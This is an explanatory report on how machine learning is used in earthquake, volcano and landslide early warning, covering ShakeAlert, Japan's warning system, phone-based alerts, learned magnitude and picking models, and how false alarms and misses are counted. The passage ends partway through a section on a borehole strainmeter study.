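# Machine learning in earthquake, volcano and landslide warning, and who answers when a warning fails

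## What do these warning systems do, and where does machine learning come in?

Earthquake, volcano and landslide warning systems combine instruments, software, expert judgement and communication channels so that people can act before a hazard reaches them. Government agencies run most of them. The Japan Meteorological Agency warns the Japanese public of earthquakes, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates ShakeAlert, which has sent public alerts in California since 2019 and in Oregon and Washington since 2021. Companies run some too, most visibly Google, whose Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones as sensors. Boone and Rodriguez reported in *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (2026) that millions of people received phone warnings when earthquakes struck California, Venezuela and Japan within a few days of each other in June 2026.

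Researchers and agencies have been replacing parts of these systems' software with machine learning models, which engineers fit to past records instead of writing the rules by hand. The change affects both accuracy and responsibility. Courts have already examined failed warnings, most famously after the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, and using these models makes it harder to establish who decided what.

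### From sensor to protective action

Earthquake, volcano and landslide warnings all pass through the same stages. Sensors record ground motion, gas, rainfall or the creep of a slope, and software uses the recordings to estimate what is happening or about to happen. A person or a program decides whether the estimate justifies an alarm, someone sends a message, and people or machines act on it. USGS summarises these stages as "detect, deliver, protect" in its *Earthquake Early Warning Overview*. In its ShakeAlert system, a network that will have nearly 1,700 sensors sends data to processing centres, where software estimates the earthquake's location, its size and the shaking to expect. If the estimate passes a threshold, USGS issues a message to licensed partners, who deliver the alert to phones or use it to slow trains and close valves.

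A correct estimate doesn't help if the warning arrives too late. Rowan (2022), in *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role*, a report to the US Congress, found that alerts sent over the federal emergency channels often took more than five seconds and reached phones after the intense shaking, and sometimes never arrived. Phone apps generally delivered the same alerts in under five seconds.

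The three hazards differ most in how much time there is to issue a warning. For an earthquake it is seconds, because the alert goes out only after the rupture has begun. McGuire, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Warning Times from the ShakeAlert® Earthquake Early Warning System*, studied the Pacific Northwest and concluded that even a great offshore earthquake would give most people only seconds to tens of seconds of warning, with 50 to 80 seconds possible only far from the epicentre. Nobody can check an alert in that time, so software has to issue it unaided, and any human control has to come earlier, in the system's design and settings.

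Eruptions usually allow hours to weeks of warning. Rising magma breaks rock, deforms the ground and releases gas, so an observatory can watch the signs build, raise the alert level and advise an evacuation. *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting*, a study of data-scarce volcanoes, lists Pinatubo in 1991 and Merapi in 2010 among the eruptions that observatories forecast successfully. About 400,000 people left their homes around Merapi, according to Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*. But the signs can be faint or absent, as they were before Ontake, in Japan, erupted in 2014 and killed 63 people.

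Landslide warnings can come anywhere from minutes to days ahead. An agency that knows how much rain a region's slopes can take may warn a day before a storm, while sensors in a gully may detect a flow of mud and rock only minutes before it reaches a road. Murray, Stankovic and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterisation of precursory seismic activity towards early warning of landslides* that the triggers are well understood. It is harder to tell when a particular slope is about to fail.

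### Prediction, forecast and early warning

This report uses "early warning", "forecast" and "prediction" in separate senses, though people often mix them up in ordinary speech. An early warning is an alert sent before the harm arrives; for earthquakes, the rupture has already begun by then. A forecast gives the probability of an event in a given place and period. The Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, for instance, puts the chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles region within 30 years at 60%. A prediction states that a particular event will happen, and under the definition in USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, it must give the date and time, the location and the magnitude.

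Agencies issue earthquake forecasts and early warnings but no short-term predictions, because nobody has found a sign that reliably precedes a large earthquake. The best-known apparent success at prediction came in February 1975, when small tremors and odd animal behaviour prompted Chinese authorities to evacuate the city of Haicheng before a magnitude 7.3 earthquake. But such tremors are seldom followed by a large earthquake, and according to USGS's *PubTalk 1/2018 — ShakeAlert* (2018), the next big earthquake in China had no precursors and killed thousands. The US Congress hoped for prediction when it set up a national earthquake programme in 1977, but in 2018 it replaced the duty to develop prediction procedures with early warning.

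Earthquake prediction has a poor record and also faces a physical obstacle. An earthquake's size is settled only when the rupture stops, according to *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026), a review of the field. Seismologists can recognise a foreshock, a smaller earthquake that comes before a larger one, only in hindsight. According to the USGS, about 5% of earthquakes worldwide are followed by a larger one nearby within a week. The review calls deterministic prediction from foreshocks statistically untenable.

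Machine learning has not solved earthquake prediction. TechNews' *預測地震有曙光？* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* that used a model trained without labels to search earthquake catalogues. The model found unusual clustering weeks to months before some large earthquakes but not others. To use this clustering as a warning, forecasters would also need to know how often it appears when no large earthquake follows. A University of Texas team won an international forecasting competition with a model trained on five years of seismic recordings, but the director of the team's institute still called prediction "an intractable problem" in UT Austin's *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials*.

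### How many seconds an earthquake allows

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave: a fast, fairly weak P (primary) wave and a slower S (secondary) wave that does more of the damage. Early warning works because instruments near the source record the P wave, and a radio or internet signal then reaches places farther away before the S wave does.

Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, write the time a person gets as a subtraction:

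warning time = S-wave arrival − moment the alert is issued − delivery delay

This example assumes that P waves travel at 6 km per second and S waves at 3.5. If an earthquake starts in the Santa Cruz Mountains, where the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake began, the S wave takes 90 ÷ 3.5, or about 26 seconds, to reach someone 90 km away in Oakland. USGS's *What if the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Had Been Operating* (2019) estimates that the first alert would go out 8 seconds after the start and take 4 more to reach a phone app. That leaves 14 seconds before the S wave arrives. A train operator's computer, with a delay of 1 second, gets 17, and a phone on the slower government channel gets 10. USGS estimates that app users in Oakland would have 15 to 20 seconds before the strongest shaking, which comes somewhat after the first S wave.

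By the same arithmetic, if the phone sounds after 12 seconds, the S wave has already travelled 42 km, and everyone inside that circle feels the shaking before the alert. Seismologists call this circle the blind zone. Each second saved shrinks its radius by 3.5 km, and dense station networks save several. When Marcou and colleagues replayed recordings of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, the first alert came after 4.6 seconds where stations were close together and after 10.4 seconds where they were sparse. USGS (2020) observed that most deaths and injuries occur in strongly shaken areas that typically lie inside the blind zone.

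How widely to send the alert depends on two quantities. Magnitude is the size of an earthquake at its source. Intensity is the strength of shaking at one place, so a single earthquake produces many intensities, which USGS grades in Roman numerals on the Modified Mercalli scale. Software has to infer the intensity where people are standing from a magnitude that is still growing. In the replay of the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake, the estimate was 5.5 after 8 seconds and 6.3 after 22. Waiting for a better estimate would use up the warning time, so designers send alerts at low expected intensities. Phone apps in ShakeAlert's area sound for expected shaking of III, which is weak, once the estimated magnitude reaches 4.5. Even with a perfect magnitude, some alerts would be wrong because shaking varies so much from place to place. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best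 Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) calculated that missed alerts would outnumber false ones even if the system had the source exactly right.

### What a learned model is, and where it can sit

A learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its builders collect past records and label them, for example by marking the moment a P wave arrives in one stretch of seismogram and labeling another stretch as only traffic noise. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the parameters until the function's output matches the labels as closely as it can. After that, the parameters usually stay fixed and the function runs on new data.

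Conventional software has far fewer adjustable numbers than a machine-learning model, and people can read its rules. A classic earthquake detector compares the average signal over the last second or so with the average over a much longer stretch, and triggers when the ratio passes a value that an engineer chose. EPIC, one of ShakeAlert's algorithms, is also conventional. It waits until four stations have triggered, then uses a formula to estimate magnitude from the largest ground displacement at each station in the first seconds of the P wave. Many alerts that newspapers credit to "AI" come from programs of this type.

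Of the steps in a warning system, machine learning is most established in picking, which means marking when a seismic wave arrives at a station. Knowable Magazine's *AI is changing understanding of earthquakes* reports that this is now so standard that authors no longer put "machine learning" in their papers' titles. In the article, the seismologist Mostafa Mousavi, who builds such tools, says they are faster than human analysts and at least as accurate. But the quality of their training labels limits their accuracy, and *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) documents widespread errors in the datasets researchers use.

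A related job is distinguishing earthquakes from other vibrations, which is especially important in phone networks because people drop their phones and carry them around all day. Models can also estimate an earthquake's magnitude. *SeisMamba* (2026) presents one that does this from a single station's recording. It improved the trade-off between speed and accuracy on a worldwide set of recordings and remained usefully accurate in a region excluded from its training data. The paper still calls for validation in a complete warning system, where, unlike in a benchmark, alerts take time to arrive and people act on them.

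For volcanoes and landslides, the model typically outputs a score for an event that has not begun. Ardid and colleagues' model takes continuous seismic recordings and gives the chance of an eruption in the next 48 hours. They pooled records from 24 volcanoes because most volcanoes have erupted too few times under observation to train a model on their records alone. Murray and colleagues trained a model to find the small seismic events that accompany the early stages of slope failure, using about ten years of continuous, partly labelled recordings from near a slope.

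The last place machine learning can come in is the threshold, the model output above which an alarm goes out. Software can search for the best value, but only after someone has assigned costs to false alarms and missed eruptions. At Whakaari, a New Zealand volcano, Ardid and colleagues found that the benefit peaked at a threshold of 0.89 under their cost assumptions. False alarms made up most of the cost below 0.5, and missed eruptions did above 0.9. A person usually sets the threshold, which can change the number of alarms more than the choice of model does.

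### Counting alarms when the event is rare

To judge a model, an evaluator divides time into periods and checks, for each one, whether an alarm went out and whether the event happened. In an invented example, a model scores a volcano every 48 hours for 10,000 periods, about 55 years, and the volcano erupts 20 times.

| | Eruption | No eruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 18 hits | 499 false alarms | 517 |
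| **No alarm** | 2 misses | 9,481 quiet periods | 9,483 |
| **Total** | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is the share of events that an alarm preceded, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of event-free periods with an alarm, here 499 of 9,980, or 5%. The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that no event followed, here 499 of 517, or 97%, despite the low false positive rate. Press reports and even some papers confuse the last two measures, which have different denominators.

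Nothing is wrong with the model. An alarm raises the chance of an eruption from 0.2% to 3.5%, about seventeenfold. But 5% of a very large number of quiet periods swamps 90% of a very small number of eruptions. With *b* for the base rate (how often the event happens in an ordinary period), *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false positive rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

*hb* ÷ (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

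If the same model monitored a restless volcano that erupts in one period out of five, it would produce 1,800 hits and 400 false alarms, and its false alarm ratio would fall to 18% with no change to its parameters. Overall accuracy is just as misleading. In the table, the model is right in 95% of periods, while a model that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.8%.

The statistician Robert Matthews gives a rule of thumb that a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right unless the false positive rate is lower than the base rate. For the quiet volcano above, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to under 0.2% for half the alarms to be true. Matthews doubts that anyone will find an earthquake precursor with so few false positives, since devastating earthquakes are rare even in Japan. The statistician Thomas Lumley (2015) calculated that one proposed prediction method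 would cause six evacuations a year with no earthquake. A tenfold improvement would still leave more than one every two years. Going by the foreshock figure, an agency that raised an alarm after every earthquake, in case a bigger one followed, would be wrong about 95 times in 100.

Real eruption data look much like the invented table. In a retrospective test, which uses past events with known outcomes, Ardid and colleagues' model raised 40 false alarms at Ontake and caught the one eruption. Its false alarm ratio was 98%, and its hit rate was 100%, based on that single event. The number of false alarms also depends on how evaluators count them. If a volcano stays noisy for a fortnight, an evaluator can record one long false alarm or seven 48-hour ones, so two studies can report different ratios for the same model.

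Earthquake early warning avoids most of this problem because it detects earthquakes that have already begun. Once several stations have recorded a P wave within seconds of one another, an earthquake is almost certainly under way, though the strength and location of the shaking remain uncertain. A single station is more prone to false alerts, because it records noise all day and a damaging earthquake perhaps once in decades. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Limitations of the Earthquake Early Warning* attributes such alerts to accidents, lightning and faulty equipment.

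## How does machine learning turn the first seconds of an earthquake into an alert?

The shortest route from ground motion to alarm is on-site warning, in which software estimates the shaking from the P wave at a single station without working out where the earthquake began or how big it is. Taiwan's National Center for Research on Earthquake Engineering uses a machine-learning model for this estimate in a warning system for schools, where 98 seismic stations feed 3,514 broadcast stations.

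### One station and six numbers

In the method from *Rapid on-site peak ground acceleration estimation based on support vector regression* (2013), the software collects three seconds of vertical ground motion once the P wave arrives and computes six numbers, or features. Three are the peak acceleration, velocity and displacement during those seconds. The others are the predominant period (roughly how long one oscillation takes, which tends to be longer in larger earthquakes), a running total of acceleration regardless of direction, and the integral of squared velocity, which tracks the energy passing the station. Seismologists chose these features by hand, and machine learning begins only after the software has computed them.

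A support vector machine, a much smaller kind of model than today's neural networks, converts the six numbers into an estimate of peak ground acceleration. That is the strongest acceleration the site will feel, and it usually comes with the S wave. The prediction has the form

peak ground acceleration = *b* + Σ *wᵢ* *K*(*xᵢ*, *x*)

where *x* holds the features of the new earthquake and *xᵢ* those of the *i*th past record. *K* measures how alike the two are. A common choice, exp(−γ|*xᵢ* − *x*|²), equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Training sets *b* and the weights *wᵢ*. Records that the function already predicts to within a set tolerance get a weight of zero, so only the rest, called support vectors, count in the sum. In effect the software compares the new P wave with a stored collection of old ones. If the resulting estimate exceeds the threshold, the alarm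 sounds.

Over 15 years of Taiwanese records, the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 20.89 gal, or about 2% of gravity (one gal is 1 cm/s²). If the errors followed a bell curve of that width at every level of shaking, and the model estimated 100 gal at a school with a threshold of 80, the true peak would fall below the threshold about one time in six. The real error in strong shaking is probably larger, because weak shaking dominates any 15-year catalogue and lowers the overall figure.

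If P waves travel at 6 km per second and S waves at 3.5, the gap between their arrivals grows by 0.12 seconds for each kilometre from the source. A station that waits three seconds therefore cannot warn its own site before the S waves arrive if it is within about 25 km of the source. A one-second window cuts that distance to about 8 km, and the 2013 study found that it reduced accuracy only slightly. A school can also gain time if the station that serves it is nearer the source than the school is.

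The method is least reliable for the earthquakes people most want warning of. When a P wave resembles nothing in the collection, the *K* above makes every term close to zero, and the estimate moves towards *b* however violent the shaking will be. Taiwan's 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake, which had a long and complex rupture, is a hard case. *Early Peak Ground Acceleration Prediction for On-Site Earthquake Early Warning* tests a long short-term memory network, a neural network that reads a recording step by step and carries information forward. The network predicted the Chi-Chi shaking more accurately than a support vector method had, though it generally overestimated it. The paper also suggests sounding the alarm only when the estimate exceeds the threshold in successive time windows.

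Korea's weather agency put the learned part somewhere else. In the on-site trial that Ahn, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Stable operation process of earthquake early warning system based on machine learning*, describe, a conventional trigger notices a sudden signal and a neural network then examines the next two seconds. Its job is only to pass P waves and reject S waves and noise. Ordinary formulas do the rest. One of them estimates peak ground velocity (PGV) from the largest P-wave displacement, *Pd*:

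log PGV = 1.885 + 0.905 log *Pd*

Two similar formulas use velocity and acceleration. The software averages the three results and converts the average into an intensity. For stronger shaking, a tenfold rise in ground velocity raises the intensity by about two and a half grades.

Before an alarm goes out, a second station 2 to 40 km away must also trigger within four seconds of the first. This check adds little delay, because Korean stations are within 14 km of one another and the P wave reaches a neighbouring station before the neural network has received its two seconds of data. After five seconds, the agency's conventional network method takes over.

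Ahn and colleagues wrote that no public on-site warning service yet used artificial intelligence. The system in Taiwanese schools is a counterexample, unless "artificial intelligence" means only neural networks.

### Many stations: how ShakeAlert works

ShakeAlert estimates an earthquake's source, then the resulting shaking. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system uses data from about 1,400 seismic stations and some 950 satellite-positioning stations, which track how far the ground has moved. Three algorithms process these data, each suited to a different size of earthquake.

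EPIC, which treats the earthquake as a single point, is usually the fastest of ShakeAlert's algorithms. It needs four triggered stations, and 40% of the nearby stations must also have triggered, according to ShakeAlert's description. It uses between half a second and about four seconds of P-wave data from each station and gives more weight to stations with more data. For shallow earthquakes in well-instrumented areas, the first alert typically goes out four to six seconds after the rupture begins.

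FinDer estimates the shape of the rupture. It starts when at least four neighbouring stations record accelerations above 2 cm/s². It then compares the map of peak accelerations with a library of maps computed in advance for faults of different lengths and orientations, and picks the best match. The shape matters because damage depends on distance from the rupture. In a large earthquake the rupture can extend many kilometres from the epicentre, so a town far from the epicentre may be right beside the moving fault.

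GFAST-PGD, which joined the system in March 2024, estimates magnitude from the satellite-positioning stations' data. These data are noisy, so the algorithm contributes only when the seismic algorithms have already estimated a magnitude of at least 6 and its own estimate is at least 7.

Another program merges the estimates, relying mainly on EPIC below magnitude 5.5 and on FinDer above 6.0. Standard ground-motion equations turn the merged estimate into a map of expected intensity. For the first five seconds, the system limits the alert to a radius of 100 km because early magnitude estimates tend to be too high. In May 2023, the first estimate for an earthquake near Prattville, California, was magnitude 6.4. Five seconds later it was 5.5, and the limit had prevented unnecessary emergency alerts in Sacramento.

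This chain contains no learned models. The Southern California Seismic Network's *Overview of ShakeAlert EEW Algorithms and EEW Operations at Caltech*, which shows the system as of March 2025, lists none in operation or among the candidates for future use.

Central American agencies also use conventional methods of this kind. Their operational systems run FinDer and a point-source method called the Virtual Seismologist, according to *Real-time Performance of the SED-ETHZ SeisComP Earthquake Early Warning (ESE) System*. Taiwan, Switzerland, New Zealand and Italy have tested the same package.

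### Neural pickers

A neural picker takes a stretch of seismogram and outputs, for every instant, the probabilities of a P-wave arrival, an S-wave arrival, and neither. The software marks an arrival wherever the P or S probability peaks above a threshold. The older trigger, which compares a short-term average of the signal with a long-term one, reacts strongly to background noise, as *A global-scale database of seismic phases from cloud-based picking at petabyte scale* (2025) explains. Neural pickers largely overcome this problem.

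Neural networks need more signal, though. Ahn and colleagues found that they need more than two seconds of the waveform to find a pattern in it. An analyst compiling a catalogue won't notice the wait, but two seconds can be most of the warning for someone 30 km from an epicentre. Much of the routine use of machine learning has therefore come after the alert. *Improvements from incorporating machine learning algorithms into near real-time operational post-processing* (Tepp, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers the automatic stage that refines results for small earthquakes before analysts review them.

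Two projects have run learned components on live earthquake data. In one, described in *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier*, Lux, Henson and colleagues (2024) added a learned classifier to EPIC to reduce false triggers. The resulting version, mEPIC, has run in real time since April 2023. The 2025 overview of ShakeAlert describes the production version of EPIC without a classifier, which suggests that mEPIC does not contribute to public alerts.

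The other project, dEPIC, uses a fibre-optic cable on the seabed of Monterey Bay. Laser pulses turn the cable into a dense line of strain sensors offshore, where seismic stations are scarce. According to an abstract published by INGV, Italy's geophysics and volcanology institute, a neural picker adapted to the cable marks when seismic waves arrive, and a conventional search and formula then estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude. Processing takes less than a second. Data from a straight cable don't easily show which side of it an earthquake is on, so the developers added quality scores that suppress doubtful locations.

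### Phones as seismometers

In most countries, Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones' accelerometers rather than seismic stations to detect earthquakes. When a phone is lying still and its accelerometer registers a sudden motion like that of a P or S wave, the phone sends a message with its approximate location to Google's servers. A slammed door can also trigger a message, so the servers look for many phones reporting at times and places that fit a wave spreading outward. From that pattern, they estimate where the earthquake began and how large it is.

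None of this requires a learned model. Google has publicly described the trigger on the phone, the combination of many reports and the magnitude estimate without presenting any of them as a learned model. Outsiders can't inspect the code, so they can't rule out a learned part that Google hasn't described.

In California, Oregon and Washington, Android phones deliver ShakeAlert's estimates. McGuire and colleagues describe two levels of alert, both starting at magnitude 4.5. Phones show a silent notification where the predicted intensity is III and sound a loud alert where it is V. MyShake, an app from the University of California, Berkeley, also passes on ShakeAlert's alerts. It is active on over 2 million phones in California and collects their acceleration records for research on ground motion and buildings.

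### Models that combine stations

Transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots, suit a seismic network because they can process data from many stations together. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built one called SENSE in *An Attention-based Framework with Multistation Information for Earthquake Early Warnings*. For each station, the input is the recorded acceleration along three axes, plus longitude, latitude and height. Convolutional layers, which scan the recording for short patterns, compress it into a list of numbers. The model then applies attention, a calculation that sets how much each station's data should count when estimating the shaking at every other station. Without calculating a magnitude, it estimates the shaking at all the stations, including those the waves haven't reached yet.

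SENSE can express its answer as a probability curve made from several bell curves. The chance that peak acceleration exceeds a level *u* is then

*P*(acceleration > *u*) = Σ *aₖ* *Pₖ*(acceleration > *u*)

where *aₖ* is the weight of the *k*th bell curve and *Pₖ* the chance under that curve alone. As an invented example, give 70% of the weight to a curve centred on 5% of gravity with a standard deviation of 2, and 30% to one centred on 12% with a standard deviation of 4. The chance of exceeding 8.1% comes to 29%. An operator who set the threshold at 20% would send an alarm, and one who set it at 50% would not. A single best estimate hides that choice.

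Huang and colleagues also gave each station its own learned numbers, to capture local effects such as soft soil that amplifies shaking. This makes the model harder to use in new places, because a newly installed station has no such numbers until someone retrains the model. On Japanese and Taiwanese recordings, SENSE matched or beat other recent models. The test was fairer than some because all the records of any one earthquake were used either for training or for testing. When records of the same earthquake appear in both, a model can score well by recognising the earthquake from a neighbouring station's record in the training data.

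### Why great earthquakes are hard

A rupture travelling at about 3 km per second takes some 17 seconds to break a 50 km fault from end to end, and the largest earthquakes go on for minutes. But EPIC estimates magnitude from at most four or five seconds of P wave at any station. Seismologists have long argued over whether a large earthquake starts differently from a small one. If it did, a good enough model might identify it at once. Borehole measurements of strain in rock show no strong difference, which suggests that the first seconds mostly don't contain the information a model would need to predict the final size.

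Magnitude estimates from the early P wave level off as earthquakes grow, a problem called saturation. In the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, EPIC produced its first solution 15 seconds after the start and put the magnitude at 5.6, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026). One unit of magnitude is about 32 times the energy, so that estimate was low by a factor of more than 100 in energy. The distance between the offshore rupture and the stations on land made the error worse. Taiwan's weather agency did better with the magnitude 7.4 earthquake near Hualien in April 2024, which its system estimated at 6.8 at 15 seconds, according to Wu and Lin (2025) in *Magnitude determination for Earthquake Early Warning using P-Alert low-cost sensors*.

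ShakeAlert handles saturation by switching from one algorithm to the next as the rupture grows. During the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019, it gave the EPIC algorithm so much weight that the system's magnitude estimate couldn't have reached 7.1 even if the data links had worked properly. Now FinDer and then GFAST-PGD take over from EPIC, and the software caps EPIC's own estimate below 7.5.

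Japan has used PLUM alongside source-based methods since 2018. PLUM doesn't estimate magnitude. It takes the shaking measured at a station and predicts similar shaking within 30 km. Because it relies on measured shaking, its predictions can't saturate, but it also can't warn far ahead.

Besides saturation, a learned magnitude model has the problem that there are few great earthquakes to learn from, since each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes roughly ten times rarer. Fahim, Muhib and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Earthquake Magnitude Classification from Initial P-Waves*, collected 7,318 South Asian earthquakes from 30 years and trained a transformer to sort them into five magnitude classes from seven seconds of P wave. It was right for 76% of the 513 test earthquakes, but 279 of them were in the smallest class, so a program that always answered "magnitude 3 to 3.9" would have scored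 54%. Only eight test earthquakes reached magnitude 7. The model classed five of them correctly and put one of magnitude 7.8 a class too low. Eight cases are too few to show whether its true success rate on large earthquakes is nearer 30% or 90%.

Real earthquake records are scarce, so researchers also use simulated ones. Dybing, Melgar and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting earthquakes in noisy real-time GNSS data with deep learning*, trained a filter for satellite-positioning data on more than 700,000 synthetic records mixed with real noise, and saved the real earthquakes for testing. On the Ridgecrest sequence, the filter chose usable data better than a simple signal-to-noise rule, which would reduce the error in magnitudes from an algorithm like GFAST.

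Conventional algorithms need simulated earthquakes too, because today's stations have never recorded a large rupture on, say, the Hayward Fault beside San Francisco Bay. Lux, Henson and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Detections by Reducing Problematic Triggers*, replayed five simulated magnitude 7 ruptures of that fault through EPIC. For both kinds of algorithm, the simulations are limited to the behaviour built into them.

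Song, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *The development of AI-based earthquake early warning system in China* that the Fujian Earthquake Agency runs two machine-learning modules live, one that estimates magnitude and one that removes interference from the recordings. They have also developed machine-learning versions of the other steps, from recognising an earthquake to predicting the damage zone. In offline tests on earthquakes from Sichuan and Yunnan, the machine-learning estimate came within one magnitude unit of the true value four seconds sooner than the existing system's. Four seconds is a large gain for an early warning, but one unit is a wide margin, since it can separate an earthquake that cracks plaster from one that brings down buildings.

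### Regions left out of training

Seismic waves fade at different rates in different crust, and stations differ in their soil and noise. A model can learn these local patterns without anyone noticing, because the usual test draws its earthquakes from the same places as the training set. Testing on a region left out of training exposes the problem. *SeisMamba*, the 2026 paper on a single-station magnitude model, removed all 5,478 recordings from Chile and Taiwan, trained the model on the rest of the world and tested it on those two. The average error rose from 0.16 magnitude units on the ordinary test to 0.28.

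That is still a useful estimate, but *SeisMamba* takes a 30-second recording as its input, and the test results don't show how well it works with only the first three or four seconds of P wave. It processes 32 recordings in 0.55 milliseconds, but computation was never the main delay, since waiting for the ground to move takes thousands of times longer.

Fahim and colleagues also found that their transformer did worse when applied to other regions, and recommended retraining it locally. That is difficult for countries without a dense network of stations, which most need single-station models but have the fewest local recordings to retrain them on.

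The table shows how little of the learned work has reached the public. "Partly" means that a learned component feeds conventional software.

| System | Operator or developer | Method | Learned? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School warning system | National Center for Research on Earthquake Engineering, Taiwan | Support vector machine estimates peak acceleration at one station | Yes | Deployed |
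| ShakeAlert | USGS and partner universities | EPIC, FinDer and GFAST-PGD | No | Deployed |
| National warning system | Japan Meteorological Agency | Source estimates and PLUM | No | Deployed |
| Android Earthquake Alerts | Google | Reports from many phones | No learned part described | Deployed |
| Virtual Seismologist and FinDer | Central American agencies | Point-source and fault-shape estimates | No | Deployed; on test elsewhere |
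| Fujian modules | Fujian Earthquake Agency, China | Magnitude estimation and removal of interference | Yes | Running online |
| Korean on-site warning | Korea Meteorological Administration | Neural P-wave filter, formulas, second station | Partly | Trial |
| mEPIC | Berkeley and ETH Zürich | EPIC with a learned classifier | Partly | Real-time test |
| dEPIC | Berkeley and partners | Neural picker on a seabed cable | Partly | Running in real time in Monterey Bay |
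| SENSE | Taiwanese researchers | Transformer combining stations | Yes | Research |
| Satellite-positioning filter (2026) | Dybing and colleagues | Neural network selects usable data | Yes | Research |
| South Asian magnitude model (2026) | Fahim and colleagues | Transformer, seven seconds from one station | Yes | Research |
| *SeisMamba* (2026) | University of Sydney and partners | Neural network, 30 seconds from one station | Yes | Research |

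## How often are earthquake alerts wrong, and what goes wrong?

Between October 2007 and March 2024, one in five of Japan's public earthquake warnings was false, and more than a third of strongly felt earthquakes came with no warning. These figures come from the Japan Meteorological Agency, which compares its alerts with the recorded shaking every year. ShakeAlert and Google's Android system also have accuracy figures, but each set measures a different kind of error, so nobody can rank the three systems by their percentages.

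### Japan's yearly check

The agency sends a public warning when it expects shaking of at least "lower 5" on the Japanese intensity scale, which runs from 0 to 7 and splits 5 and 6 into lower and upper steps. Since February 2023 it has also warned of strong long-period motion, the slow swaying that affects tall buildings. For weaker shaking it issues a lower-grade alert called a forecast, which also comes after the rupture has begun. Up to March 2024 it had issued alerts for 17,485 earthquakes, including public warnings for 298.

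In 60 of the 298 cases (20%), shaking did not reach intensity 4 anywhere, and the agency counts these as false alarms. Of the 257 earthquakes that reached intensity lower 5 or more somewhere, 92 (36%) had no warning, so the hit rate was 64%.

The false alarm ratio depends heavily on that choice of intensity 4. A warning means people should expect lower 5, yet it counts as correct if the shaking reaches only 4. Recorded shaking reached lower 5 or more for only 165 of the 298 warnings, so requiring that level would put the false alarm ratio at about 45%. Each earthquake is also counted as a whole, so a warning that covers a dozen prefectures counts as correct if one station in one of them records a 4.

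The agency also scores its forecasts by area. For each earthquake with an observed or expected intensity of at least 4, it checks whether the expected intensity in each forecast area was within one step of the strongest shaking recorded there. In 2024, 78.8% of areas met this test. One step is a generous margin near the warning threshold, because an area with an expected intensity of 4 and a recorded intensity of lower 5 counts as a success, even though only lower 5 justifies a warning.

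Neither measure accounts for how long a warning takes. When a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck off Sanriku, in north-eastern Japan, on 20 April 2026, the software's first estimate came 5.3 seconds after detection and was magnitude 4.7. The estimate had risen to 6.2 by 11 seconds, and the public warning went out after 19.8 seconds. The agency counts this as a hit, whether or not the warning reached the nearest coast before the S wave. Luck played a large part in the hit for the magnitude 7.6 Noto earthquake of 1 January 2024. A magnitude 5.9 earthquake began 13 seconds before it, the software treated the two as one event, and the first warning went out 6.5 seconds before the larger rupture started.

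Treating separate earthquakes as one usually makes warnings worse. After the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, aftershocks came so close together that the software often combined several into one large earthquake and predicted far too much shaking. The two fiscal years to March 2012 account for 44 of the 60 false alarms. In all other years, 16 of 190 warnings were false, about 8%. The Japan Meteorological Agency has changed its methods repeatedly since 2011, and in the year to March 2024 it recorded one false alarm in 39 warnings and three misses among 27 earthquakes. The three missed earthquakes were small, between magnitude 4.3 and 4.6, and each caused strong shaking at only one station. People that close to a small earthquake would probably have been in the blind zone anyway.

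In June 2024, a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in Noto set off warnings from Tohoku to the Kinki region, around Osaka, because the warning software estimated its magnitude as 7.4. Noguchi, in *2024年の緊急地震速報の発表状況および6月3日の石川県能登地方の地震による過大予測への対応*, traces the overestimate to an error in location. The software briefly placed the source under Toyama Bay at a depth of 30 km. The software uses the estimated source to calculate how long the P wave should last at each station. The wrong source made this window too long, so the software included the much larger S wave in a formula meant only for P waves.

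The agency's remedy was to stop measuring once the ratio of horizontal to vertical motion, which rises when the S wave arrives, reached 2. In a replay, this lowered the estimate from 7.4 to 7.0, still one unit too high.

### ShakeAlert and the fibre-optic comparison

*The Government's Earthquake Warning System Has a 30% Accuracy Rate* (Phelan, July 2026) reported 79% accuracy for a method using fibre-optic cables, against 30% for ShakeAlert. The 79% comes from a study by Sawi, McGuire and colleagues (2026), *Rapid earthquake magnitude classification via P-wave strains from borehole strainmeters*, which, as its title suggests, used borehole strainmeters rather than fibre-optic cables.

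Sawi and colleagues asked whether four seconds of P wave are enough to tell an earthquake of magnitude 5.4 or more from a smaller one. They chose 5.4 because the government's emergency phone alerts go out to 60 km from the epicentre at that size, compared with 25 km at magnitude 5. Their training data came from borehole strainmeters, which measure how the surrounding rock stretches and squeezes. They computed statistics from each recording, kept the three that were most useful and least alike, and trained an ensemble of decision trees on them. The strongest predictor was the amount of low-frequency motion, between 0.2 and 0.5 cycles per second.

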